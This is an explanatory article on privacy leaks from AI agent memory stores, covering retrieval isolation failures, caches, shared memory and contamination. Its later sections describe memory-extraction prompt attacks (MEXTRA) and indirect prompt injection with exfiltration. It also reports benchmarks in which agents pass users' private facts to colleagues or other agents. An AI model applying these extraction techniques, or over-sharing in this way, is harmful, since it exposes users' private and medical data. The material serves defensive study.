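# How memories stored by cloud AI agents leak: retrieval errors, prompt injection, inversion and misconfiguration

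## What a hosted memory store keeps and how an agent uses it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' servers, and since 2024 they have increasingly kept information about their users between conversations. They keep it in a *memory store*, which is a hosted database or set of files. Each item in the store, such as a past question, a summary or a fact about the user, is a *record*. An agent is a language model that answers questions and also acts through tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a company's database. Agents use memory stores too, and these may hold the history of an agent's work along with facts about people.

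Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, that a model's billions of parameters almost never change in response to a chat. Instead, the application saves notes and sends them back to the model with later messages. The notes that persist between sessions are called *long-term memory*. They typically sit in ordinary storage, where the operator, or anyone else who gains access, can look up, correct or delete a single item.

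### From a conversation into the store and back

Suppose a user tells her assistant on Monday 4 May 2026 that she is seeing a cardiologist at 9:30 on Tuesday of the following week. A model processes the exchange, picks out anything likely to be useful later, and writes "The user has a cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30." The software saves this sentence, usually with her account identifier and the date.

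The memory store also has to find a saved sentence when a later question uses quite different words. Many systems do this with an *encoder*, a model that turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an *embedding*. The embedding represents the text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A *vector database* stores embeddings and finds the records whose embeddings are nearest to that of a new query.

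On Friday the user opens a new conversation and asks when next week she could fit in two hours with the auditors, without mentioning the doctor. The encoder turns her question into an embedding, and the database returns the nearest records, including the appointment. The software then copies the text of those records into the *prompt*, which is everything the model receives before it answers: the operator's instructions, the retrieved records and the question. The model replies that any morning except Tuesday would do. If it has a calendar tool, it may also send the auditors an invitation for Wednesday.

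This is the write, retrieve and apply cycle. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six phases (writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing and forgetting) because an attack may enter at one phase and do its damage at another. For example, a false record written in May can influence a tool call in July, when nobody is looking at the original conversation any more.

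The retrieval step has a simple rule. Let *q* be the new query, *q<sub>i</sub>* the text under which the store has filed record *m<sub>i</sub>*, and *f* a function that scores how similar two texts are. *Top-k retrieval* returns the *k* records with the best scores:

$$R_k(q) = \{\, m_i : f(q, q_i) \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest scores in the store} \,\}$$

With an encoder *E*, a common choice for *f* is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

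$$f(q, q_i) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(q_i)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(q_i) \rVert}$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The question about the auditors is (0.6, 0.8), the appointment is (0.8, 0.6), a note about a gluten allergy is (1, 0) and a note that the user prefers Python is (0.8, −0.6). The three memories score 0.96, 0.60 and 0 against the question, so with *k* = 2, the appointment and the allergy note go into the prompt.

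The allergy has nothing to do with auditors, but it was returned because the rule always returns *k* records, however poor the last match is, unless the designer adds a minimum score. A more serious gap is that *f* compares only the meanings of records, not who owns them. A separate filter has to enforce *user isolation*, the rule that a user's session can read only that user's records. Many operators keep the records of several *tenants*, meaning customers or users whose data should stay apart, on the same infrastructure. Without the filter, the retrieval rule, working exactly as written, would rank this user's appointment near the top for a stranger's question about heart clinics.

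Besides embeddings, Lin and colleagues list keyword matching, graphs of linked facts and mixtures of these as ways to search. The ownership problem is the same for all of them.

### Four forms of memory

The appointment in the example is an extracted fact, a sentence that a model wrote to record information from a conversation. Users can also tell the agent what to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a user asking Gemini to remember that they don't own a car.

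Agents that do repetitive work often keep a log of past queries and solutions instead. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists task traces, tool outcomes, procedural lessons and past mistakes among the things such systems retain, along with user preferences. For example, an agent might answer a clinic's questions about its patient database. A receptionist asks which of Dr. Lind's patients missed an appointment in April, the agent writes a database query that works, and the software saves the question with the query. When a colleague asks something similar, the agent retrieves the pair and uses it as an example. The saved question, *q<sub>i</sub>*, is exactly what the receptionist typed, including any patient's name. Sharing the log makes it useful to colleagues, but also risks exposing what each of them typed.

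The other two forms are searches over past chats and summaries that go into every conversation. Until recently, Anthropic's assistant Claude had particularly clear versions of both.

### Claude's daily summary and its replacement

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that a web page could make Claude send a user's details to an outsider, and described how Claude's memory worked as of July 2026. Once a day, the software summarized the user's recent conversations in a few paragraphs, which it then added to every conversation. The model could also search the full history with a tool named `conversation_search`.

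If the daily pass kept the cardiologist appointment in its summary, the appointment was in Friday's prompt whatever the user asked about. With the search tool, the original conversation stays out of the prompt until the model runs a search. The search can then return more detail than any summary, including the user's own words and perhaps her symptoms. An attacker who has slipped instructions into a conversation can take the summary directly from the prompt, but must get the model to run a search to reach the rest.

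Anthropic has since replaced the daily summary for all but a small number of Team and Enterprise organizations, according to its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that chat shares with Cowork, the company's product for longer tasks. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the change is therefore available in the next conversation, without waiting for a daily update.

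Under the new design, Claude does not save health information by default. It would save the cardiology appointment only if the user had switched on sensitive topics, and it would show her a notice each time it saved a memory about one of those topics. Anthropic excludes some information regardless of the setting, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers and immigration status.

That default applies only to what Claude writes to memory. The conversation stays in the chat history, and on paid plans the search over past chats is also on by default. Anthropic excludes several kinds of chat from the search, including incognito chats and those in which Claude used linked financial accounts, but it does not list ordinary conversations about a heart condition among them. So the same fact can be absent from the topics and still appear in a later prompt.

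### How ChatGPT and Gemini do it

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three generations of ChatGPT's memory. The first, from April 2024, was a list of saved memories that the model wrote during a conversation, mostly on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which selects what to keep from the chat history without anyone asking. The third, which OpenAI began to release in June 2026, bases the whole system on that process and shows the user a summary page.

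Dreaming also revises records as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a past trip once July is over. This fixes a fault in the old list, which kept describing trips as planned after they had ended. But the same process would turn the appointment, a calendar entry nobody needs after 12 May, into a lasting piece of medical history.

Besides conversations, OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on plan and region. OpenAI warns that the memory summary page may leave out details that the model can still use, so a user who finds no cardiologist there cannot conclude that ChatGPT has no record of one. The model may also add a remembered location or diet to a web search query. This is helpful, but it means that part of a record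 can leave the prompt during normal use.

Google's Gemini relies more on fetching data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how the model issues tool calls to search a user's connected Google apps, and how that search builds on Google's work on dense retrieval (retrieval by embeddings). A user's e-mails and photos can exceed the model's window of one million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude, so Google selects and condenses the relevant pieces into the model's working memory, a technique it calls context packing. Gemini could therefore find out about the cardiologist from a clinic's confirmation e-mail, even if the user had never mentioned the cardiologist to it. She would first have to connect Gmail, a setting that Venkatachary says is off by default. He adds that the model is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss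 such data if the user asks.

Gemini gained its own memory summary page in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that the page sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and that users can edit them and see a history of changes. Google says the page is limited to paying adult users in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, reports that the page can also show health details. She asked Gemini, in Afrikaans, to remember that she had two cats, and found the fact in her summary in English. The entry was a model's rewording of what she had said, and rewording can introduce errors.

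### What the stores contain

The best public evidence of what a real store contains comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For this study, 80 regular ChatGPT users donated copies of their data, which they had obtained under the GDPR, the European data protection law. The exports include a record of each call to the tool that wrote saved memories. From these records the researchers recovered 2,050 entries, which came from 1,058 conversations and 65 of the 80 users.

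Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have counted an entry as unprompted if the user's request was worded differently. The phrases they list are English, and more than half of the participants lived in continental Europe. The true share of unprompted entries may therefore be somewhat lower than 96%, but the search would have to have missed a great many requests for unprompted entries not to be the majority.

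Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the entries. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and data in the law's special categories in 7%. Those categories include health, religion and ethnicity, and health was the most common. Small percentages of entries add up across a person's history, so 54% of participants had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had something about their health. (These shares must refer to the 65 people with memories, because the paper also reports that 91% of participants had personal data stored, and only 81% of the 80 had any entries.) On a sample of 100 entries, the model agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time, so the 28% and the 7% are better treated as orders of magnitude.

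Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy at the time was for ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked. The health entries show that ChatGPT did not reliably follow this policy.

Legal categories also miss much of what a reader of the store would learn. The researchers found psychological information in 52% of entries, most often a wish or a goal. One sample entry records a fear of failure over career decisions. Another describes a user who relies on ChatGPT for advice because they lack money and have limited access to doctors. Most entries stay close to what people typed. In a second labeling pass, GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. One request for bands like Nirvana was stored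 as a note that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is harmless, but a question about a disease could become a stored fact about the user in the same way.

All of this concerns the older saved-memory tool. Dreaming draws on whole chat histories, so there is little reason to expect its records to reveal less.

### Where someone can read a record

By Friday afternoon the cardiology appointment has appeared in five places: the database, the index, the prompt, the agent's tool calls and its answer. It can leak to an outsider in different ways from each.

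Anyone with working credentials can read the memories in the database as plain text. Anthropic encrypts memory entries at rest, which protects them if a disk is stolen but not if a faulty access rule lets strangers query the store. Exploiting such a mistake requires no knowledge of AI. Copies of a memory can also remain after the user tries to delete it.

The index holds the embedding, which is a list of numbers. If the ownership filter fails there, a search returns one user's record in another user's session, with no attacker involved. The embedding also carries enough of the text's meaning that someone who obtains it can reconstruct the sentence, or much of it, which is called *embedding inversion*.

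Once the record is in the prompt, the model can repeat it. When several people share one memory, as with the clinic's log, any of them may be able to get the others' records by asking in the right way. An outsider with no account can try *indirect prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page, document or tool result so that the agent reads and follows them.

Such instructions help the outsider only if the data can leave the system, which tool calls make possible. Any action that sends data out, such as a web request or an e-mail, is an *exfiltration channel*. A malicious tool can collect whatever the agent passes to it. If the agent saves a hidden instruction as a memory, the instruction can still affect later sessions after the page it came from is gone.

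The last place a record can leak is the agent's answer, which can reveal the record without quoting it. Suppose an assistant manages a user's diary and tells the auditors on her behalf that Tuesday morning is impossible because of a visit to the heart clinic. The auditors have never seen the store, but they can work out most of the record. In *output inversion*, an attacker does this systematically, reconstructing a hidden prompt or memory from what the model returns. This can work with *black-box access*, which is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Embedding inversion requires the attacker to get hold of the stored embeddings first, but it works even when the agent isn't running. In *membership inference*, a narrower attack, someone who already suspects that a particular record exists uses the agent's behavior to find out whether it is in the store.

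## Retrieval that returns another user's memories

If the ownership filter is missing, an ordinary search can return one user's record to another. Even with a filter, the results depend on whether the software applies it before or after the search.

Suppose two strangers, Alice and Bob, use the same assistant and both see a physiotherapist. Alice asks the assistant when her next session is. Each embedding again has two numbers, this time with a length of 1, so the cosine is a plain dot product. Alice's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the store holds four records:

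| Record | Owner | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy on Thursday at 16:00 | Bob | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| Physiotherapy on Monday at 8:00 | Alice | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Sprained an ankle while running | Bob | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Insurance covers ten sessions | Alice | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

With *k* = 2 and no filter, the search returns Bob's session first and Alice's second. Neither record's text shows whose it is, so the model may well tell Alice to come on Thursday. That would reveal part of Bob's medical schedule to her, and she would miss her own appointment.

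A designer might add a filter after the search. The software takes the two best matches and drops the one that belongs to Bob. Alice no longer sees Bob's record, but she gets only one result although she has two records, and with *k* = 1 she would get none. The problem gets worse as the store grows. If Alice owns 10 of a million records, and hers rank no better than anyone else's, the top 100 will include one of hers in only about one search in a thousand. Fetching more records before filtering helps, but the number needed depends on how many similar records other users have. Alice could also guess from a missing result that someone else has a closer record.

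If the filter comes before the search, the software ranks only Alice's records. They score 0.96 and 0.60, and she gets both. Writing *M* for the store and *M<sub>u</sub>* for the records that belong to user *u*, the two designs are:

$$\text{filter after: } R_k(q; M) \cap M_u \qquad\qquad \text{filter before: } R_k(q; M_u)$$

Lin and colleagues state the security requirement formally as principal-scoped retrieval, meaning that every query must return only records the person asking is authorized to read. Both designs meet this requirement. A search that always returned nothing would also meet it, so they also require the agent to do better on authorized tasks with its memory on than with it off.

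### How records get separated from their owners

Storage overhead is part of the reason a service can leak memories by omitting one query condition. *RedMem-Store* (2026), which describes the memory service of the social network RedNote, contrasts two ways of storing many users' memories. In the isolated layout, each user has a separate collection, so queries need no user filter. But each collection has its own segments, indexes, settings and change log, and RedNote has to manage memories for 400 million users. The shared layout spreads this overhead by putting everyone's memories in one collection, but then only the user-ID filter separates one user's memories from another's.

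Some databases group tenants into shared partitions. Milvus, an open-source vector database, uses a hash to assign each tenant to one of a fixed number of partitions. Searching only that partition is faster, but the search still needs a tenant filter because many tenants share the partition.

A filter also has to cover every route to the data. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested several memory systems and found that one, AgentMemory, failed the test of isolation between users. According to a later issue report, AgentMemory's shared search path did not filter by agent.

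*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often a memory service shared by several agents of one tenant leaks records when it has no boundary between those agents. In 164 probes that sought records outside the caller's scope, semantic search returned such records 43.9% of the time (95% interval: 37% to 52%). In another 28 that sought records within scope, it missed the permitted record 14.3% of the time. In a separate experiment, none of 80 probes crossed from one fleet of agents to another. A company that tests only the separation between customers could therefore miss a leak between its own departments.

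Default settings can also cause leaks. In May 2026 *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, described a flaw in the chat memory of Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java applications. Spring AI stores messages under a conversation ID and supplied a default ID. If a developer didn't replace it, one user could see another's data. The flaw's severity rating is high, at 7.5 out of 10. It doesn't involve embeddings, and applications can avoid it by setting their own ID for each conversation.

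#### Caches

A cache without filters can leak one customer's data to another even when the memory store behind it filters perfectly. A *semantic cache* saves money by storing each question's embedding with its answer, then reusing the answer when a new question is similar enough. With a threshold of 0.95, the cache would reuse an answer saved for a question at (0.6, 0.8) when Alice asks one at (0.8, 0.6), because their similarity is 0.96. If the first question came from another customer, Alice gets an answer that the model wrote from that customer's records. The memory store's filter can't prevent this because the store is never searched. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), from the software blog tianpan.co, recommends including the tenant's ID in every cache key, even for caches that a framework adds without the developer's knowledge.

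In the best-known case of a shared cache mixing up users, which involved no embeddings, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users were seeing titles from other people's chat histories. This was a year before ChatGPT gained its saved-memories feature. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache. The servers kept a pool of open connections and reused each one for many requests. If a server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for the new request and caused an error, but when the type matched, a user received somebody else's data.

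OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The company sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user requesting it.

#### Summaries and lessons

Agents also write new records from old ones, and the new record may have no obvious owner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent turns her preferred methods and parameters into general lessons in a playbook shared by the group. When a colleague asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the direction of her unpublished work, even though it never copies her notes into the answer.

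A system can guard against this by letting someone read a derived record only if they may read all of its sources. If Alice and Bob may read one source, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob should be able to read a summary of both. Lin and colleagues likewise call for a separate release check on summaries and merged graphs that covers every contributing entry. Under this rule, a summary of many people's records soon has no permitted readers, so developers may be tempted to declare such summaries harmless and skip the check.

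### Three places to check the owner

According to Lin and colleagues, *MemLeak* (Mudgal et al., 2026) tested remedies with synthetic users and traced the leak to pooled retrieval. They report its finding that partitioning the store, filtering by the owner recorded with each entry, and checking ownership of the returned text can each block the leak.

These defenses fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use more than one. Giving each user a separate partition means a programmer can't forget to restrict a query to its owner, but this is the expensive isolated layout, and it doesn't protect a cache in front of the store. A filter by owner is cheaper, but it works only if every search path includes it. The check on returned text catches both a forgotten filter and a mixed-up cache, and it resembles the one OpenAI added in 2023. Used alone, however, it filters only after the search, so some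 of Alice's results can be missing. It works best when an owner filter has already run. It should then find nothing to remove, so any removal is a sign that an earlier step has failed.

All of these depend on the label that names the owner, and software sometimes loses labels. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) therefore treats a record as private whenever its sharing policy is missing or malformed. An agent can read a record only if it owns the record or the policy explicitly marks it as shared. The system's core enforces this rule, so a mistaken or manipulated model cannot bypass it. With every record set to private, there were no exposures in 450 trials. As written, though, the rule distinguishes between agents rather than users, so an agent that serves both Alice and Bob still needs a separate check on the user.

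### What happens when colleagues share a memory

Alice and Bob are strangers, so clearly neither should receive any of the other's memories. Colleagues who use one assistant need to share some memories and keep others separate, and the models themselves have to decide which to share.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 workplace scenarios to measure how well agents share the facts a task needs without revealing any to people who should not have them. In one family of scenarios, a hospital coordinator decides whether to discharge a patient. The attending physician knows whether the patient is stable, a physiotherapist knows whether he can walk, and a social worker knows whether he has support at home. Fixed rules determine the correct decision, which can always be reached without violating anyone's privacy. Each fact is labeled with whether the task needs it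 and which people may have it. The researchers count a *visibility violation* when a fact reaches a user who should not have it, or a store that this user's agents can read.

In the comparison of memory designs, each user had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents could message each other. Without persistent memory, the rate of visibility violations was between 14.9% and 28.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. With a hybrid memory, in which each agent has a private store and can also read and write a common one, the rate rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

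Sharing did help the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. The rate of inappropriate facts in their messages also fell, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest privacy prompt. Gupta and colleagues don't count this drop as progress, because the agents were writing fewer messages and looking things up instead in the common store, which now held the private facts.

The absolute rates need careful interpretation. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run, so a single run would show fewer violations. A fact in a readable store may also never have been read. Human annotators agreed with the visibility labels in 80.6% of cases, so who should have known what is open to some dispute. These caveats don't explain the difference between the two designs, since the same rules applied to both.

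*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) applied a stricter standard to older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 1,000 scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and in each a coordinating agent passes work to a second agent. Typically, an agent has access to 29 private fields and needs 3 of them. The benchmark records a leak whenever at least one unnecessary field appears in a channel. Across 4,979 runs, this happened in the shared memory in 46.7% of runs, in the messages between agents in 68.8%, and in the final answer in 27.2%, so an auditor who reads only the answers would miss most of the leaks.

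El Yagoubi and colleagues say they mainly measure over-sharing within the system. A scheduling agent that passes a full medical record to its partner breaks the principle of data minimization, even if no outsider reads the record. The 46.7% therefore measures how much private material accumulates where a later mistake could expose it. The shared memory did not add to the number of leaking runs, because whenever it leaked, a message or the final answer had leaked too.

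Half of the scenarios included no attack, but the memory leaked about as often in those as in the rest. The leak rate was 46.4% in benign runs, 48.2% with a weak adversary and 45.9% with a strong one. At least with these models, ordinary helpfulness was enough to cause leaks. In one place the paper attributes the high leak rate of messages to attacks, but its own breakdown shows messages leaking in 69.3% of benign runs.

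Filtering the final answer did little to stop leaks through the agents' internal channels. In a smaller set of benign scenarios, an output sanitizer cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied a similar filter to messages and memory writes in 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The agents completed fewer tasks (73.9% instead of 78.6%), mostly because some needed data that the filter had removed, but that loss seems acceptable for a hospital.

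### The right owner and the wrong audience

An ownership check would not have stopped the assistant from telling the auditors about its user's visit to the heart clinic. The assistant was working for her and correctly retrieved her own record, but it disclosed the visit to people who should not have heard about it.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) calls this cross-audience leakage, and places the authorization check before the record enters the prompt. Once the diagnosis is in the prompt, preventing a leak depends on the model withholding it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. When Gupta and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent access to all the facts in a scenario, it passed on 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant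 to the decision but weren't.

So the model leaks private details stored next to the information required for a task, rather than secrets at random, and memory records tend to combine the two. "Cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30" includes the reason for the appointment, although the auditors need only the time. Gupta and colleagues found that supplying a cleaned version of the useful fact, along with a warning about the private detail, reduced such leaks substantially. They call this an idealized condition because somebody has to know in advance which part a future task will need. That isn't so hard for calendars, where an assistant could store the busy hours separately from the reason.

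Filtering the agent's findings afterward also works, but it removes some necessary facts. The most economical filter tested, PrivacyChecker, reduced the rate of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to 6% and lowered the share of necessary facts that the agent gathered from 97.0% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues describe another approach, EP-Mem, which lets users set disclosure rules, with exceptions for particular audiences, and applies them from storage through to the answer.

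However, rules for single records can fail to protect information that an agent infers by combining them. Suppose a manager tells an agent in March that everyone on the Falcon project will lose their job in June. In April, she mentions that Marta has joined Falcon. She doesn't say in either conversation that Marta will lose her job, but an agent with both records can work it out. If someone then asks it to draft the July rota for a wider group, it might explain that Marta will have left by then.

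*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) calls this cross-session inference and introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for it with 288 synthetic cases. In each case, the sensitive relation can be inferred only by combining several sessions, and the agent has an ordinary task that does not require knowing that relation. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same reader model, along with two controls, one with the full history and one with none.

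If an agent reveals nothing about Marta, the memory system may have failed to deliver one of the clues, or the model may have received both without combining them. MemJoin separates these cases, which matters to anyone choosing a system, because one that leaks little only because its search is poor will leak more when somebody improves the search. The main finding is that what an agent reveals depends less on which facts it can see than on how they connect. Checking records one at a time for sensitive content would therefore miss much of the problem, since a record like the April one, "Marta has joined Falcon", looks harmless.

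### When one person's convention changes another person's answer

The cases so far involve disclosure, in which someone learns something they shouldn't. Shared memory can also cause *contamination*, in which one user's record makes a later user's answer worse without revealing anything. The later user may never find out that the record was involved.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contamination from innocent requests. In its opening example, a user of a clinical database asks how many patients there were last year, explaining that she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and saves the exchange. A colleague then asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent applies the first user's definition without telling him and gives him the wrong number.

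They wrote 34 such conventions and tested each on up to three related tasks from other users, running each task three times with GPT-4o as the agent. Two of the datasets used EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records by writing code and keeps a shared log of questions and solutions, like the clinic's log described earlier. The third used a simulated Slack workspace in which the agent has everyone's past conversations in its context. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent solved correctly on its own, then measured how often the earlier exchange changed the result. They also tested a sanitizer, a model that rewrites each exchange before it is saved to remove personal preferences and local definitions.

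| Dataset | What users share | Contaminated results | With sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (intensive care records) | Log of questions and code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU (intensive care records) | Log of questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | Conversations | 57% | 6% |

The sanitizer nearly solved the problem in Slack. In one case, the agent tells a user that the general channel is reserved for official announcements, and the user accepts this. Later, another user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is the general channel. The agent posts it in a different channel, halving the survey's reach. If the sanitizer removes the remark about announcements, nothing is left to mislead the agent.

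The clinical log contains code as well as text, and the sanitizer left much of the code unchanged. It could delete the sentence "round costs to the nearest dollar" but leave the rounding function in the saved solution, where the agent could copy it. In eICU, contamination from rules of this kind fell from 67% to 7%. In MIMIC-III, where one question often needs several of the 17 tables, the agent relied more on the saved code, so contamination fell only from 69% to 47%. Conventions about the whole procedure were the hardest to remove because they shape the order of the steps and can't be deleted as a single line. In MIMIC-III, the sanitizer reduced contamination from them only from 44% to 41%.

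Yang and colleagues conclude from their rates that contamination is prevalent, which goes further than the experiment supports. They designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks related to those conventions. The 57% to 71% is the chance of a wrong result once a misleading precedent is in the store and someone asks a matching question. How often that happens in a real clinic is unknown, but people may not notice when it does. In eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which look just like right ones, and in the other 2% the agent returned nothing.

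Preventing disclosure and preventing contamination also require removing different things from stored memories. The sanitizer is meant to keep the request and its factual content, so it could remove a receptionist's private definition of "last year" but keep the name of the patient she asked about. A tool that strips names would remove the patient's name and leave the definition. Giving each user a separate log prevents both problems, but colleagues can then no longer learn from each other's work.

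### Sharing on purpose

Whether that loss matters depends on the users. Strangers gain too little from each other's memories to justify the risk, so a consumer assistant should keep each user's memories separate. A team benefits more from sharing, as the 14 to 25 points in *PiSAs* suggest, but the risk is also greater because a curious colleague can ask the agent outright for other people's records.

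The sensible compromise is to keep records private unless something deliberately promotes them to the common store. Promotion is then the critical step, and *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes a realistic way to test it. The researchers give each simulated user nine pieces of identifying information and a set of personal facts. Individual survey answers determine which facts count as private, so the same kind of fact may be private for one user and not for another. The researchers put the facts in files with neutral names in the user's project folder. A half-filled loan application, for example, is called `form.txt`. An agent may open the file while exploring the folder for an unrelated task.

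The test then checks four things about each private fact: whether the agent opened the file containing it, whether the fact reached the model that writes memories, whether it entered the user's own store, and whether it entered another user's store. A leak into another user's store could have several remedies, and the results of these checks show which to choose. If the agent opens files it doesn't need, the operator can restrict its access to them. If private facts enter only the user's own store, the promotion step is working, although the user may still not want them kept.

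Code and procedures need a further check on the receiving side. Yang and colleagues suggest labeling each saved item with its user, task and scope, validating it again before it is reused in another user's session, and generating fresh code from a cleaned description instead of copying the old solution. Lin and colleagues describe a system, Zep Agent Skills, that does something similar for learned procedures. When one group publishes a procedure to another, the record of past runs shows why the first group's agent learned it, but the receiving group still decides whether its own users may run it.

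Permission to read a record can also change after the agent has shared it. Lin and colleagues propose a test with a project assistant that has stored a restricted software configuration for a collaborator. The collaborator keeps access in one version of the history, loses it in another, and loses it but later regains it in a third. After he loses access, the next handover note should leave the configuration out, even though earlier notes included it. After he regains access, the assistant could still wrongly refuse him because its memory contains the earlier refusal.

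## Extracting records from a shared memory by asking for them

The staff who share the clinic's agent can't open its log of past questions, but the agent reads a few of those questions as examples each time it answers. A receptionist who gets the agent to repeat them learns what her colleagues typed, including patients' names. She needs only black-box access, which every user has.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*. They tried their memory extraction attack, MEXTRA, on EHRAgent, the medical agent that answers questions by writing code, and on RAP, an agent that shops in a simulated web store.

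### What the request has to achieve

An attacker can easily get other people's records into the prompt, because top-k retrieval normally returns somebody's questions even when the request resembles nothing in the log. Getting the agent to output those records takes more care.

A request for "all your data" is ambiguous, so EHRAgent might search the hospital's database for patient data or repeat the operator's instructions. The first part of a MEXTRA prompt, the *locator*, therefore specifies the past questions that the agent has just received as examples and requests them before any other task.

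The second part, the *aligner*, asks for the questions in a form that the agent can output. A chatbot could print them, but EHRAgent returns whatever its code produces, so the aligner asks for code that outputs the list of questions. RAP acts by clicking and typing on web pages, so the aligner tells it to type the questions into the store's search box. Without this guidance, the attack may fail even if the model complies, because the software around the model can't use a reply in the wrong form.

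### What thirty prompts extracted

Both agents ran on GPT-4o with 200 records in the store, and Wang and colleagues sent each of them 30 prompts. EHRAgent gave up 50 different past questions and RAP gave up 26. The two agents retrieve different numbers of records per prompt, so a fair comparison needs the *extraction efficiency*, which divides the number of unique records extracted by the most that *n* prompts could have returned:

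$$\text{extraction efficiency} = \frac{\text{unique records extracted}}{n \times k}$$

| Agent | *k* | Most that 30 prompts could return | Unique records extracted | Extraction efficiency | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 4 | 120 | 50 | 0.42 | 25% |
| RAP | 3 | 90 | 26 | 0.29 | 13% |

Refusals explain little of the shortfall, because in up to 87% of attempts the agent returned every record it had retrieved. The attacker's main problem was that the prompts kept retrieving the same records. If RAP had returned all 90 records, each of its 26 questions would have appeared three or four times on average. A better attack on these agents would mainly need to retrieve a wider variety of records.

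### Which records come up

EHRAgent's retrieval uses *edit distance*, the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. This number can never be smaller than the difference in length:

$$d(a, b) \ge \big|\, |a| - |b| \,\big|$$

Suppose the attacker's prompt has 200 characters. A saved question of 40 characters is at least 160 edits away, while one of 150 characters may be as few as 50 edits away. The longer question will usually rank higher, regardless of topic, so the attacker can reach different parts of the log by varying the length of her prompts.

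Extraction is harder when a store retrieves records by cosine similarity. Every attack prompt contains much the same request, so the prompts' embeddings stay close together and tend to bring up the same records. Wang and colleagues extracted more from stores that used edit distance than from stores that used cosine similarity. To move the embeddings apart, the attacker has to add words on different topics, such as a heart drug in one prompt and an insurance form in the next. The encoder determines how far the added words move the embedding, so two stores with identical contents but different encoders can return different records for the same prompts.

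A larger store yielded more records, since a new prompt is less likely to retrieve the same ones as the last prompt. But the maximum share that a fixed number of prompts can extract falls as the store grows. Thirty prompts with *k* = 4 can return at most 120 records, which is 60% of a store of 200 but only 12% of a store of 1,000. A designer could also lower *k* so that each prompt can reveal fewer records, but the agent then has fewer examples to learn from.

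### Learning from earlier answers

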